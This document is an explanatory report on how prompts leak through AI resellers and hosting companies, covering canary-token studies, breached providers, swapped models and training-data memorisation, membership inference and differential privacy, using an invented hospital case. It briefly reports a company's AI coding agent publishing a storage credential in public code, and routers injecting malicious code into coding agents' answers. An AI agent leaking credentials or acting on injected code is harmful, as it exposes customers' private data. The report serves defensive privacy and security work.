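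## Protecting prompts sent through resellers and hosting companies

Anyone with a home computer can check whether a reseller's storage is public. Detecting whether someone copies prompts as they pass through is much harder, because the copying leaves no trace at the customer's end. The security company Dragos found a way to detect some of this copying from outside. Between July and November 2026, it sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services and waited for somebody to use the secrets.

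### The route of a prompt

In the invented case, a request for an urgency rating travels as follows:

1. The hospital's software encrypts the request so that only the reseller's server can decrypt it.
2. The reseller decrypts it, checks the hospital's account and privacy settings, and chooses a host.
3. The reseller encrypts the request again, this time for the host.
4. The host's entry server decrypts it, checks the reseller's account and passes it to a machine that runs the model.
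5. That machine generates the rating.
6. The rating returns through the same companies, which decrypt and re-encrypt it on the way.

Each encrypted connection covers only one part of the request's route. The hospital's software can confirm that it is connected to the reseller, but it has no connection to the host, so it cannot tell which host received the request.

| Place | What it can read | What it may store | What it can change |
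|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller's server | The whole prompt and answer | Logs for billing and support | The prompt, the answer, the choice of host and model |
| Host's entry server | The whole prompt and answer | Request logs, including rejected requests | The prompt and the answer |
| Machine that runs the model | The whole prompt and answer | Cached text, error reports | The model and the answer |
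| Host's monitoring and test systems | Whatever the host copies to them | Security logs, samples of prompts | Usually nothing |

A prompt can pass through more than one reseller. A router is a reseller that chooses among many hosts for each request, and one of those hosts may itself be a reseller. Some sellers have no agreement with the model's developer at all. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes one called Poison Claude, which collects the $100 credits that Amazon gives new cloud customers and uses them to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models. The answers come from the real models, so a buyer has little reason to suspect that an unknown seller can read every prompt.

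A trusted execution environment (TEE) at the host doesn't protect prompts from an intruder who gets into the program that runs the model. In November 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, on a server belonging to NEAR AI, which sells confidential inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as they were processed, including those in confidential mode.

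### What zero data retention covers

A provider that promises zero data retention (ZDR) still has to hold each prompt in readable form while the model processes it. ZDR therefore protects prompts much better after processing than during it.

Suppose the invented hospitals send 1,000 messages a day and an intruder spends ten days inside the host. If the host keeps logs for 30 days, the intruder can copy 30,000 old messages and 10,000 new ones. Under ZDR the intruder can copy only the new ones, so far fewer messages are exposed, but patients who write during those ten days are still unprotected.

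A zero-data-retention (ZDR) promise binds only the company that makes it, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out. A reseller with a ZDR policy can delete its own copy of a prompt immediately and still forward the prompt to a host that keeps prompts for a month. ZDR works along the whole route only if the reseller uses hosts that all offer it and each host keeps its promise.

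Even a provider that keeps its promise usually allows exceptions:

- Features that need storage, such as uploaded files and large overnight jobs, fall outside many ZDR agreements. Notion's transcripts at Fireworks AI probably leaked through a gap of this kind.
- Billing records survive. They can show when a hospital sent a request and how long it was, though not what it contained.
- The law may require a company to keep data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in The New York Times's copyright case. OpenAI said that the order did not affect customers with ZDR agreements, since it had no logs of their requests to preserve.
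- Safety and security checks may copy some or all of a prompt.

Safety checks are the most disputed of these exceptions. Model companies want to catch customers who use their models to hack or build weapons, and such a customer can split the job into requests that each look harmless. A company that deletes every request immediately cannot connect those requests later. It also cannot search past prompts to see who has already used a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards.

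Customers with confidential data object that a store of everyone's prompts would attract thieves, and that they cannot control who searches it. An automated check that runs while the prompt is in memory, and keeps only the requests it flags, would satisfy most of these customers, but it would miss someone who splits a harmful task across several requests. The provider could instead store prompts encrypted under a key that the customer holds, but a criminal would refuse to hand over the key. Neither compromise gives both sides what they want, so the hospitals in the hypothetical example should ask what the host's safety system copies, who can read the copies and when it deletes them.

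### How canary tokens reveal a reader

A canary token is a fake secret placed in data so that any use of it reveals that someone has read the data. The bait in the Dragos study included access keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, host names, web links and passwords that existed nowhere else, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. An AWS key of this kind works in four steps:

1. The researcher creates a real key for an account with nothing in it.
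2. The researcher puts the key in one prompt and records the time, the route and the privacy settings of that prompt.
3. AWS logs every attempt to use the key, with the network address it came from.
4. The researcher looks up the key and finds the prompt it came from.

Suppliers don't have to cooperate with the test or even know about it. Thieves have good reason to try a key quickly, before its owner cancels it. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) quotes a security specialist, Meer, as saying it is "really hard" for an attacker who finds a cloud key not to try it once. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a separate case that year in which thieves took 53 canary AWS keys from decoy servers and tried to use each one on Amazon's cheapest AI model within ten seconds.

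A canary identifies which prompt somebody read, but if the prompt passed through both a reseller and a host, the canary may not show where the leak happened. The researcher can narrow down the source by sending one group of canaries through the reseller and another directly to the host. If thieves use only keys from the first group, the leak is probably at the reseller or on its connection to the host.

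### Three breached hosts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings. None of the providers knew about the break-in until the researchers told them. Dragos, where HD Moore is chief research officer, published the results on 19 November and did not name the providers. Moore also created Metasploit, a well-known program for testing security.

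The earliest breach dated back to mid-July. The fullest evidence comes from the largest breach. The researchers sent a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in only one request, to a single provider during a few short periods in late October. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attacker stole every request sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. That suggests the attacker was copying traffic at the provider's entry server, so a check on the machines that ran the models would probably have found nothing wrong.

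The thief tested some of the planted keys within hours and used them to list storage folders, search the places where AWS customers keep passwords, and try to create new users to keep access after a key was cancelled. Tens of thousands of commands to AWS eventually used the planted keys.

The same attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both. On 1 November the attacker added ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but used it only to confirm that the keys still worked.

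Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore as writing, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The providers processed real customers' requests alongside the test prompts, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied the real requests too. This is an inference, since Dragos receives no alert when someone uses a real customer's secrets. But an attacker copying everything at the entry server could not have told a test prompt from a real one.

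### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Other leaks involved no break-in. One inference marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that some sellers were undercutting the rest, then logging and reading the prompts they received, which may be worth more to them than the fee.

The people involved looked like individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to the researchers' servers. The same computer then tested several of the planted AWS keys.

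The researchers had sent one of those keys only through a separate router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this. The researchers also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that they couldn't identify.

Dragos did not name the marketplace or the router. A customer who had read and accepted the router's privacy policy could still have had their prompts read by a stranger in France.

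### The links that MiniMax opened

A third group of findings concerned a Chinese AI developer, whose systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that the researchers sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or ZDR, so the setting evidently didn't prevent this. The developer's systems also opened the links in prompts sent to US hosting companies that resell its models, so a customer who chose a US host to keep data in the country would have been mistaken about where the prompts went.

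Dragos did not name the developer in its write-up. According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), Reuters later reported that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax. OpenRouter, a large router, had already emailed its users about MiniMax. 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that the test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them, and that OpenRouter advised users to replace their keys.

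In an explanation published on 24 November, MiniMax said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically, including links from zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests. The company said it had switched the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and had deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

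This plausibly explains most of what Dragos saw. Security systems do open links to check for malicious pages, though one that waits two days or more would be slow to warn anybody. Such a check, though meant to protect people, can create the copy that ZDR is supposed to prevent.

Two observations are harder to explain as automatic scanning:

- Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it.
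- After the link-opening stopped on 22 October, a program on a different cloud tried to download private code collections mentioned in prompts to MiniMax's models.

In the Feishu case, the researchers had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so they concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But MiniMax says its security logs contained links, so an employee investigating the complaint could have found the whole link there without seeing the rest of the prompt. Even so, a secret from the prompt was still readable after 24 days. MiniMax did not comment on the chat or the download attempts, according to The News International. By deleting the stored links, the company may have removed evidence that would have settled the question.

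### What the other companies said

OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), announcing that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection for one model). Researchers had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

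The three providers OpenRouter removed may not be the three that attackers broke into. OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December, and it could have removed a provider for ignoring its own data policy. OpenRouter now plans to run its own canary tests, check whether hosts forward requests to others, and require evidence before it restores ZDR status to any endpoint.

The announcement links to notices from three providers. Novita's is about requests to MiniMax models, and Phala's is a preliminary incident report. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) is about some of the prompts customers sent to its shared inference service in June and July.

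Together AI's leak began with a routine test. The company had collected samples of prompts to three models, mostly on four days between 24 June and 14 July, and stored them in a private online folder. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that folder in a public code collection. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider also tested secrets found in the prompts.

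The dates overlap with the Dragos study, but that doesn't establish that Together AI was one of the study's three breached providers. The incident is still useful because the weak point was a folder of test samples, which customers probably wouldn't have known to ask about.

Atlas Cloud, a US company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It advised anyone who had used the M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash models on its platform to treat every secret in those requests as exposed. Customers should treat secrets sent to any host under investigation the same way, since replacing a password takes minutes but an investigation can take weeks and may never establish what the thief copied.

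### How far to trust the findings

Canaries reveal copying only when somebody uses the planted secrets. A thief who wanted medical records and ignored keys and passwords would have left no trace in the study, and neither would a host that stored zero-data-retention prompts but never looked at them. The true amount of copying could therefore be much higher than Dragos measured.

Some of the signals could also have innocent causes:

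| What the researcher sees | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| A server opens the link soon after the request | A security scan, or a feature that reads web pages |
| Somebody opens the link weeks later on a phone | An employee looking into an entry in a security log |
| One request checks whether a key works | A security program that tests leaked keys before warning their owner |
| Somebody uses the key to list folders and create users | None that is plausible |
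| Somebody types a planted password into a login page | None that is plausible |

Dragos also recorded a large US provider returning to a link more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has a reason to open links, but little reason to keep doing so for two months. The study's strongest evidence is therefore how thieves used the keys and passwords, and its weakest is the number of opened links.

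Dragos sells security services and benefits when companies worry about their suppliers. It also withheld the names of the breached hosts, so outsiders can't easily check its central claim. But the claim is probably more than marketing, because OpenRouter removed three providers after its own investigation and MiniMax admitted opening links from ZDR requests.

The study doesn't show how common breaches are. The number of prompts is huge, but an estimate of the rate depends on how many providers the researchers tested and how they chose them.

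### Swapped models and altered answers

A company that can read a prompt can also change the response. The most common motive is probably money. If a reseller charges $3 per million tokens for a large model but secretly uses a small one that costs it $0.30, it keeps most of the $2.70 difference.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a statistical test of whether a service is running the model it claims to offer in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They sent the same prompts many times to a commercial service and to a copy of the model they ran themselves, then compared the answers. Of 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the original weights. A host may have compressed the model to save memory, so a difference doesn't prove fraud, but the customer still isn't getting the model that others tested.

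Unofficial sellers look worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow" services, which claim to resell well-known models without official approval, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. It examined three of the services in detail. Almost 46% of its tests of a model's identity failed, and performance differed from the official version's by up to 47%. Three services are too few to represent the whole market, but researchers had relied on them.

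*Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) looked for outright attacks. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones, only about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into answers, which is dangerous when a coding agent runs the code automatically. Seventeen routers used AWS canary keys that the researchers had planted. The sample came from online shops and public forums, so a hospital with a proper contract faces a lower risk. But two routers attacked only under certain conditions, and a short trial would have missed those attacks.

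Companies on the route can alter the prompt too. Dragos found a seller that quietly added about 1,000 tokens to each prompt. The seller may have been reselling access meant for another product and passing along that product's instructions. Nobody had tested the model with the added text in front of the customer's question.

The hospitals in the invented example can test for a swapped model by sending 1,000 old messages through the reseller and comparing the ratings with those from the developer's own copy. Suppose the reseller uses a cheaper model for 20% of requests, and that model rates 5% of messages differently. That would change 1% of all ratings, or about ten in the test. If small differences between machines normally change two ratings, the hospitals would see about 12 changes and should ask the reseller for an explanation. They should spread the test messages through a normal week's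 traffic so that the reseller can't recognise them and send them all to the correct model.

A signature from the host would give firmer protection against changes on the way. The host would sign a hash of three things together:

hash(prompt as received + name of the model + answer)

The hospital computes the same hash from the prompt it sent and the answer it got, and checks it against the host's signature. If the reseller has changed a word of either, the check fails. A dishonest host can still sign a false model name, so attestation is also needed to prove which model ran. *Your Agent Is Mine* found no provider that enforced this kind of protection between the customer and the model.

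In the meantime, the hospitals should take the simpler step of having their software accept only "urgent", "soon" or "routine" as an answer and send everything else to a nurse. An attacker on the route could still change one rating into another, but could not insert a link, an instruction or code.

### Protecting the invented hospitals' prompts

#### Contract directly with the host

The hospitals' model runs at one hosting company, where the developer installed it, so the reseller provides billing and a login but no choice of hosts. A direct contract with the host would remove the reseller, which can read and change every message, along with its 30 days of logs and the storage company that holds them. Dragos likewise describes using the service provider directly as the option with the least exposure, short of running the model oneself. The contract should forbid the host to forward requests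 to anyone else.

The hospitals could also run the model themselves. The cheapest complete machine Dragos suggests is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Rating 1,000 messages a day at half a second each would take a little over eight minutes, and even a machine ten times slower would finish in 83 minutes. The hospitals would need a second machine in case the first failed, and someone to maintain both. Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work, and patient messages surely qualify.

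#### Restrict the routing

An organisation that needs a router should choose the hosts itself and block the router from using others. On OpenRouter, setting `provider.zdr` to true restricts a request to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints. Changing `provider.data_collection` from its default, `allow`, to `deny` excludes providers that may store data. A separate account setting that turns off training does not exclude providers that store prompts without training on them.

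These settings rely on what each host says about itself. Dragos recommends checking that the settings change where requests go, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. A customer can partly check this by requesting a model that no zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoint offers. If the router returns an answer instead of an error, the setting isn't working.

#### Remove secrets

A scanner should remove keys and passwords from the whole prompt, including attached documents and the fixed instructions that the software adds to each request. It should also remove private links, since MiniMax's system specifically collected links. The hospitals should require a login for any page that shows a test result.

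#### Plant canaries

If thieves copy 1% of prompts and use every secret they copy, the chance that 300 canaries produce at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The second assumption is optimistic. If thieves use only one copied secret in five, each canary has a 0.2% chance of raising an alarm, and the chance that at least one of the 300 does so falls to about 45%. The hospitals would then need roughly 1,500 canaries to bring that chance back to 95%.

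Timing also matters, because the formula assumes that each prompt has an independent chance of being copied. The thief in the largest Dragos case copied every request in the periods the researchers tested. Suppose a thief copies every prompt on three days out of 300 and none on the others, which is still 1% of prompts overall. If the hospitals send all 300 canaries on one randomly chosen day, they have a 1% chance of catching the thief, whereas if they send one every day, three are certain to be copied.

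Hospitals should use canaries that suit the thieves they attract. A password for the patient website would look more natural in a patient's message than an AWS key. For thieves who want people's details instead of passwords, hospitals can invent patients with unique email addresses and treat any message to those addresses as an alarm. The software has to add the canaries after the scanner has removed real secrets, or the scanner will delete them too. It must also keep the invented patients out of the nurses' queue.

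Somebody has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. One opened link is reason to ask the host about it. A login with a planted password justifies suspending the connection that day and replacing every real secret sent along the same route. Until the host has explained the login, the hospitals should assume that whoever used the password has the real messages as well.

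## Data that remains in trained models, and how to delete it

Parts of a patient's medical history may remain in a trained model after every file containing it has been deleted, and a hospital cannot replace a stolen medical history as it can a stolen password. In the invented case, the developer and the hosting company both hold the weights of the hospitals' model, so each may hold parts of the messages it was trained on.

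### Memorisation

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a patient's message ends in a ten-digit phone number, with one token per digit. A model that knows nothing about the number gives each correct digit a 10% chance, so it would write the whole number about once in ten billion tries. If training on the message has raised each digit to 95%, the chance becomes:

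0.95^10 ≈ 60%

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use "memorisation" for an unusually high probability of this kind and "extraction" for getting the model to write the passage out. A model can memorise text that is hard to extract. For example, a model with a 50% chance of getting each digit right would write the phone number about once in 1,000 tries. That is ten million times more often than chance, but an attacker who didn't know the number would struggle to tell it from the wrong ones.

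*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorise from 0.1% to 10% of the passages in their training text. The range is so wide that an organisation has to test its own model.

Unlike a customer who only sends prompts, someone who holds the weights can read the probabilities directly, remove any output filter and train the model further. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on new data and then got it to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. The invented hospitals' software accepts only "urgent", "soon" or "routine" as an answer, but this doesn't restrict anyone who runs the weights on another computer.

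### Extracting training text

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They supplied the book's opening words, and for Claude and GPT-4.1 they also had to bypass the model's safeguards. They tried eleven books under copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less.

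Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization* that extraction rates from Llama 3 models rose with a book's popularity. A famous book probably appears in the training data many times. A patient's message isn't widely copied in this way, but a model may still see the same patient's details repeatedly, because fine-tuning sets are small, developers often train on them several times, and the same patient may write often.

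*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) measured how repetition in training data affects what a model leaks. The researchers put email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning set between one and 50 times each, then prompted the fine-tuned model with the text that came just before each one. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, completed 16.4% of the details that had appeared five times, 64.4% of those that had appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that had appeared 20 times. Google's Gemma-2-2B leaked more at five copies, completing 46.9%, while the newer Gemma-3-1B completed only 7.7% at 20 copies.

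These conditions favoured the attacker. The model trained on the data three times, so it saw a detail with five copies 15 times. Its task was also to fill in the missing private detail, whereas the hospitals' developer trains a model to output one of three words. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines a case closer to the hospitals', using hospital discharge letters. It masks personal details in the target outputs, so the model can learn them only from its input. In Noor and colleagues' summary of the results, leakage depends on repetition, the task, the language and the model's size.

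The hospitals can reduce repetition with little effort. A patient who signs 30 messages with the same phone number puts it into the training set 30 times, even if no two messages are alike. Before training, a program can list every number, address and unusual phrase that recurs in one patient's messages and delete the repeats.

Models reproduce training text less often when nobody is trying to extract it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) found that models reproduced between 4 and 57 times as much training text when prompted with the openings of training documents as when prompted with ordinary sentences. In three of four tests, however, models given no prompt reproduced at least as much training text as those under attack, though most of it was software licences, code and templates.

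A test for extraction also needs a comparison with text the model has never seen, because a capable model can guess common phrases. If the hospitals' model completes "I have had a headache for" with "three days", it has not leaked anybody's message. Cooper and colleagues asked the model OLMo 2 32B for the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It completed passages it had never seen about 24% as often as passages from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were guesses.

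### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training set, without recovering its content. The attacker must already have the record, or most of it. If a model was trained only on messages to a cancer clinic, membership alone reveals a probable diagnosis.

The simplest attack measures the model's error on the record, because models usually make smaller errors on text they have trained on. But models also make small errors on easy text. Stronger attacks therefore compare the model's error with that of a reference model that did not train on the record, to check whether it is smaller than the text's easiness would explain.

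#### The argument that the tests were flawed

Early studies of attacks that test whether a document was in a language model's training set reported good results, but many of them used old documents as members and new documents as non-members. A program can separate those groups without access to the model, for example by checking whether a page mentions a recent election. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that such programs did better than the published attacks. One of them, which only counted words, identified 94.7% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, according to *CheckMIABench* (2026). *SoK* (2024) found the same weakness in six datasets.

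The criticism shows that the successes proved little, but models may still keep some trace of their training documents. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives good reasons why that trace might be faint: training sets are huge, models pass through the data only once, and unseen documents share many phrases with the training documents.

#### The answer from controlled tests

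Researchers answered the criticism by controlling which documents a model trained on. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on random parts of a dataset. They scored attacks by AUC, the same measure as the backdoor detectors' AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. In typical training, a strong attack scored above 0.5 but below 0.7. Training one small model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

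*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members by wording, and by date and quality where possible. A word-counting program then scored 0.50, the same as guessing, while the best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68. When the researchers deliberately brought back mismatched groups, some scores moved by as much as 0.42, enough to create or hide an effect.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated one official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, described in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they tossed a coin to decide which one to insert into the training data. The model's developer had already published a version trained without these documents, which served as an ideal reference. For new documents inserted once, the attack, which tries to identify documents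 used in training, scored 0.767, but it detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 documents, 100 of which were used to train the model. The attack would correctly flag about four of those 100 and wrongly flag 99 others. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document caught 31.4% of training documents, but in this example it would still flag about three documents wrongly for every one it flagged correctly.

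Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger than evidence about a single document. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The invented hospitals could use this test to check whether a supplier had trained another client's model on their messages. They would need to have kept comparable messages that never left the hospital, and to have access to the model's probabilities and a close reference model. Later fine-tuning would not hide much, since 89% of the average effect remained after it. Repetition also makes single documents easier to detect. The attack began to catch most training documents somewhere between four and eight copies.

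Fine-tuned models are more exposed. In separate experiments, Noor and colleagues found that a membership inference attack scored above 0.96 on several of them. The same attack scored 0.544, barely better than guessing, when used to predict which private details the model would write out. Hospitals therefore need to test for membership inference and extraction separately.

### What embeddings reveal

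The software that finds a patient's earlier messages may compare their embeddings. These lists of numbers look anonymous, so organisations may store them with less care than the text. An attacker can often turn an embedding back into text by repeated guessing:

1. A trained program makes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker computes the guess's embedding with the same embedding model.
3. A second program compares the two embeddings and corrects the guess.
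4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the match stops improving.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried to recover short health questions from their embeddings. With at most five rounds of correction, they recovered 47.4% of the questions word for word, ignoring capital letters, from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They recovered 31.6% from those made by Mistral's model and 14.8% from those made by an older open model.

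The attacker has to know which embedding model produced the numbers and be able to use it. Training the two programs for OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. The questions were 60 to 80 characters long and often followed set patterns, so the results are weak evidence about long clinical notes. But a patient's message such as "chest pain is back, new tablets make me dizzy" would fit within the limit.

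*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a way to recover text from embeddings without training a separate program for each embedding model. It reports recovering sensitive information from more than 80% of a set of company emails, and advises data owners not to store embeddings in a database they don't fully trust. The hospitals should give embeddings the same encryption, access limits and deletion date as the messages.

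### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let A be a training program that uses randomness. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results:

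Pr[A(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ (delta), usually far below 1%, is an allowance for results that break the e^ε limit.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let E be all the models that would make an attacker say "this record was in the training set". The left side is then the rate of correct guesses when the record was there, and the probability on the right is the false-alarm rate when it wasn't:

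rate of correct guesses ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

For a 1% false-alarm rate and a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

For ε = 5, the formula gives a limit of 148%, which rules out nothing. The last two rows come from swapping D and D′, which gives a slightly better limit but still no useful guarantee. A large ε helps only against an attacker who can tolerate almost no false alarms. For example, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, ε = 8 limits correct guesses to about 3%.

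#### The training algorithm

The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified version of ordinary training. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. Compute the slopes of the error, also called the gradient, separately for each example.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise to each number in the total.
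5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
6. Add this step's privacy loss to the running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

The clipping rule is:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of gradient)

In a model with two weights and a clipping limit of C = 1, suppose one patient's message gives the gradient (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8). Another message gives (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The total is (0.9, 1.2). If the random noise happens to be −0.7 and +0.5, the program uses (0.2, 1.7). Removing any one message would change the total by at most 1, and noise of about that size hides the change.

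When a training step uses only two messages, the noise that hides each message also hides what the model should learn from them. With 5,000 messages, the gradients that point the same way add up while the noise stays the same size, so private training needs large batches. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, privately from the start, using an average of about 518,000 text sequences per step (*VaultGemma*, 2025).

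Step 6 needs careful accounting. If each of 1,000 steps has ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 10. Because random losses partly cancel, a tighter theorem gives a total of about 1.6, but adds 0.00001 to δ.

An organisation also has to decide what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee (ε of at most 2) covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a sequence that appears twice counts as two records. If the invented hospitals protected each message with ε = 1, a patient with 20 messages would have a guarantee of only ε = 20, which is too weak to be useful. To protect each patient, the hospitals would have to clip the combined contribution of all that patient's messages.

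#### What private models give up

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with and without differential privacy, using ε = 5. The table shows accuracy on sorting news by topic (four choices) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (three choices):

| Model | News topics, normal | News topics, private | Sentence pairs, normal | Sentence pairs, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
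| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

With private training, the attacks recovered none of the private details, even those with 50 copies in the training data. The loss of accuracy may be larger than necessary, because the private runs kept the batch size of 64 from ordinary training. Clipping without noise barely reduced accuracy, but it only delayed the leak in Llama, which reached 38.7% at 20 copies and 100% at 50, and it made Gemma-3 leak more at 50 copies.

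Private training from the start also reduces a model's accuracy. VaultGemma, which was trained this way, answered 11.2% of questions correctly on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for the similar-sized Gemma 3. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. A test on roughly a million of its training samples found no memorised text.

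Models trained with differential privacy also make more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to write encyclopaedia articles about AI. The share of its claims that the original articles supported fell from 37.7% without differential privacy to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. This loss matters less for a model that outputs one word, such as an urgency rating, than for one that summarises a patient's history. But a model that rates urgency has to learn from rare emergencies, and differential privacy limits what it can learn from any single one.

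#### Why the guarantee and the measurements differ

The formal limit normally covers a worst case in which the attacker sees the model after every training step, knows all the other records and chooses the record that is easiest to detect. A real attacker may see only the finished model or, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out, only its outputs. In the experiment with 50 copies, the formal guarantee for a repeated phone number weakened from ε = 5 to as much as ε = 250, yet no attack recovered such a number.

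Researchers can estimate a model's actual leakage by planting test records and trying to detect them. In one such audit, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) measured an ε of about 0.09 for a model with a formal ε of 5. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that corresponds to detecting 1.1% of the planted records.

A low measurement can also mean that the attack was weak, and only the formal limit covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Modi and colleagues note that the best audits of DP-SGD come within about 30% of that limit, some of them using only the finished model, so leakage close to the worst case can happen in practice. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) adds that models with the same ε and δ can leak different amounts in practice.

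The hypothetical hospitals should probably train a private version of the model with large batches and compare it with the original. If accuracy fell from 94% to 84%, the nurses would see 100 more wrong ratings in every 1,000 messages, and some would be missed emergencies. It would then be better to remove repeated details and keep tight control of the weights.

### Deleting the data

Deletion starts with the map of where the data went, and takes five steps.

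The hospital asks each supplier on the map to search all its copies of the data for the patient's code. The supplier also searches for a distinctive phrase from the messages, because stray copies may not have the code attached.

To prevent new copies, the hospital adds the patient to an exclusion list that its software checks before every export. Otherwise the next routine transfer would send the messages out again.

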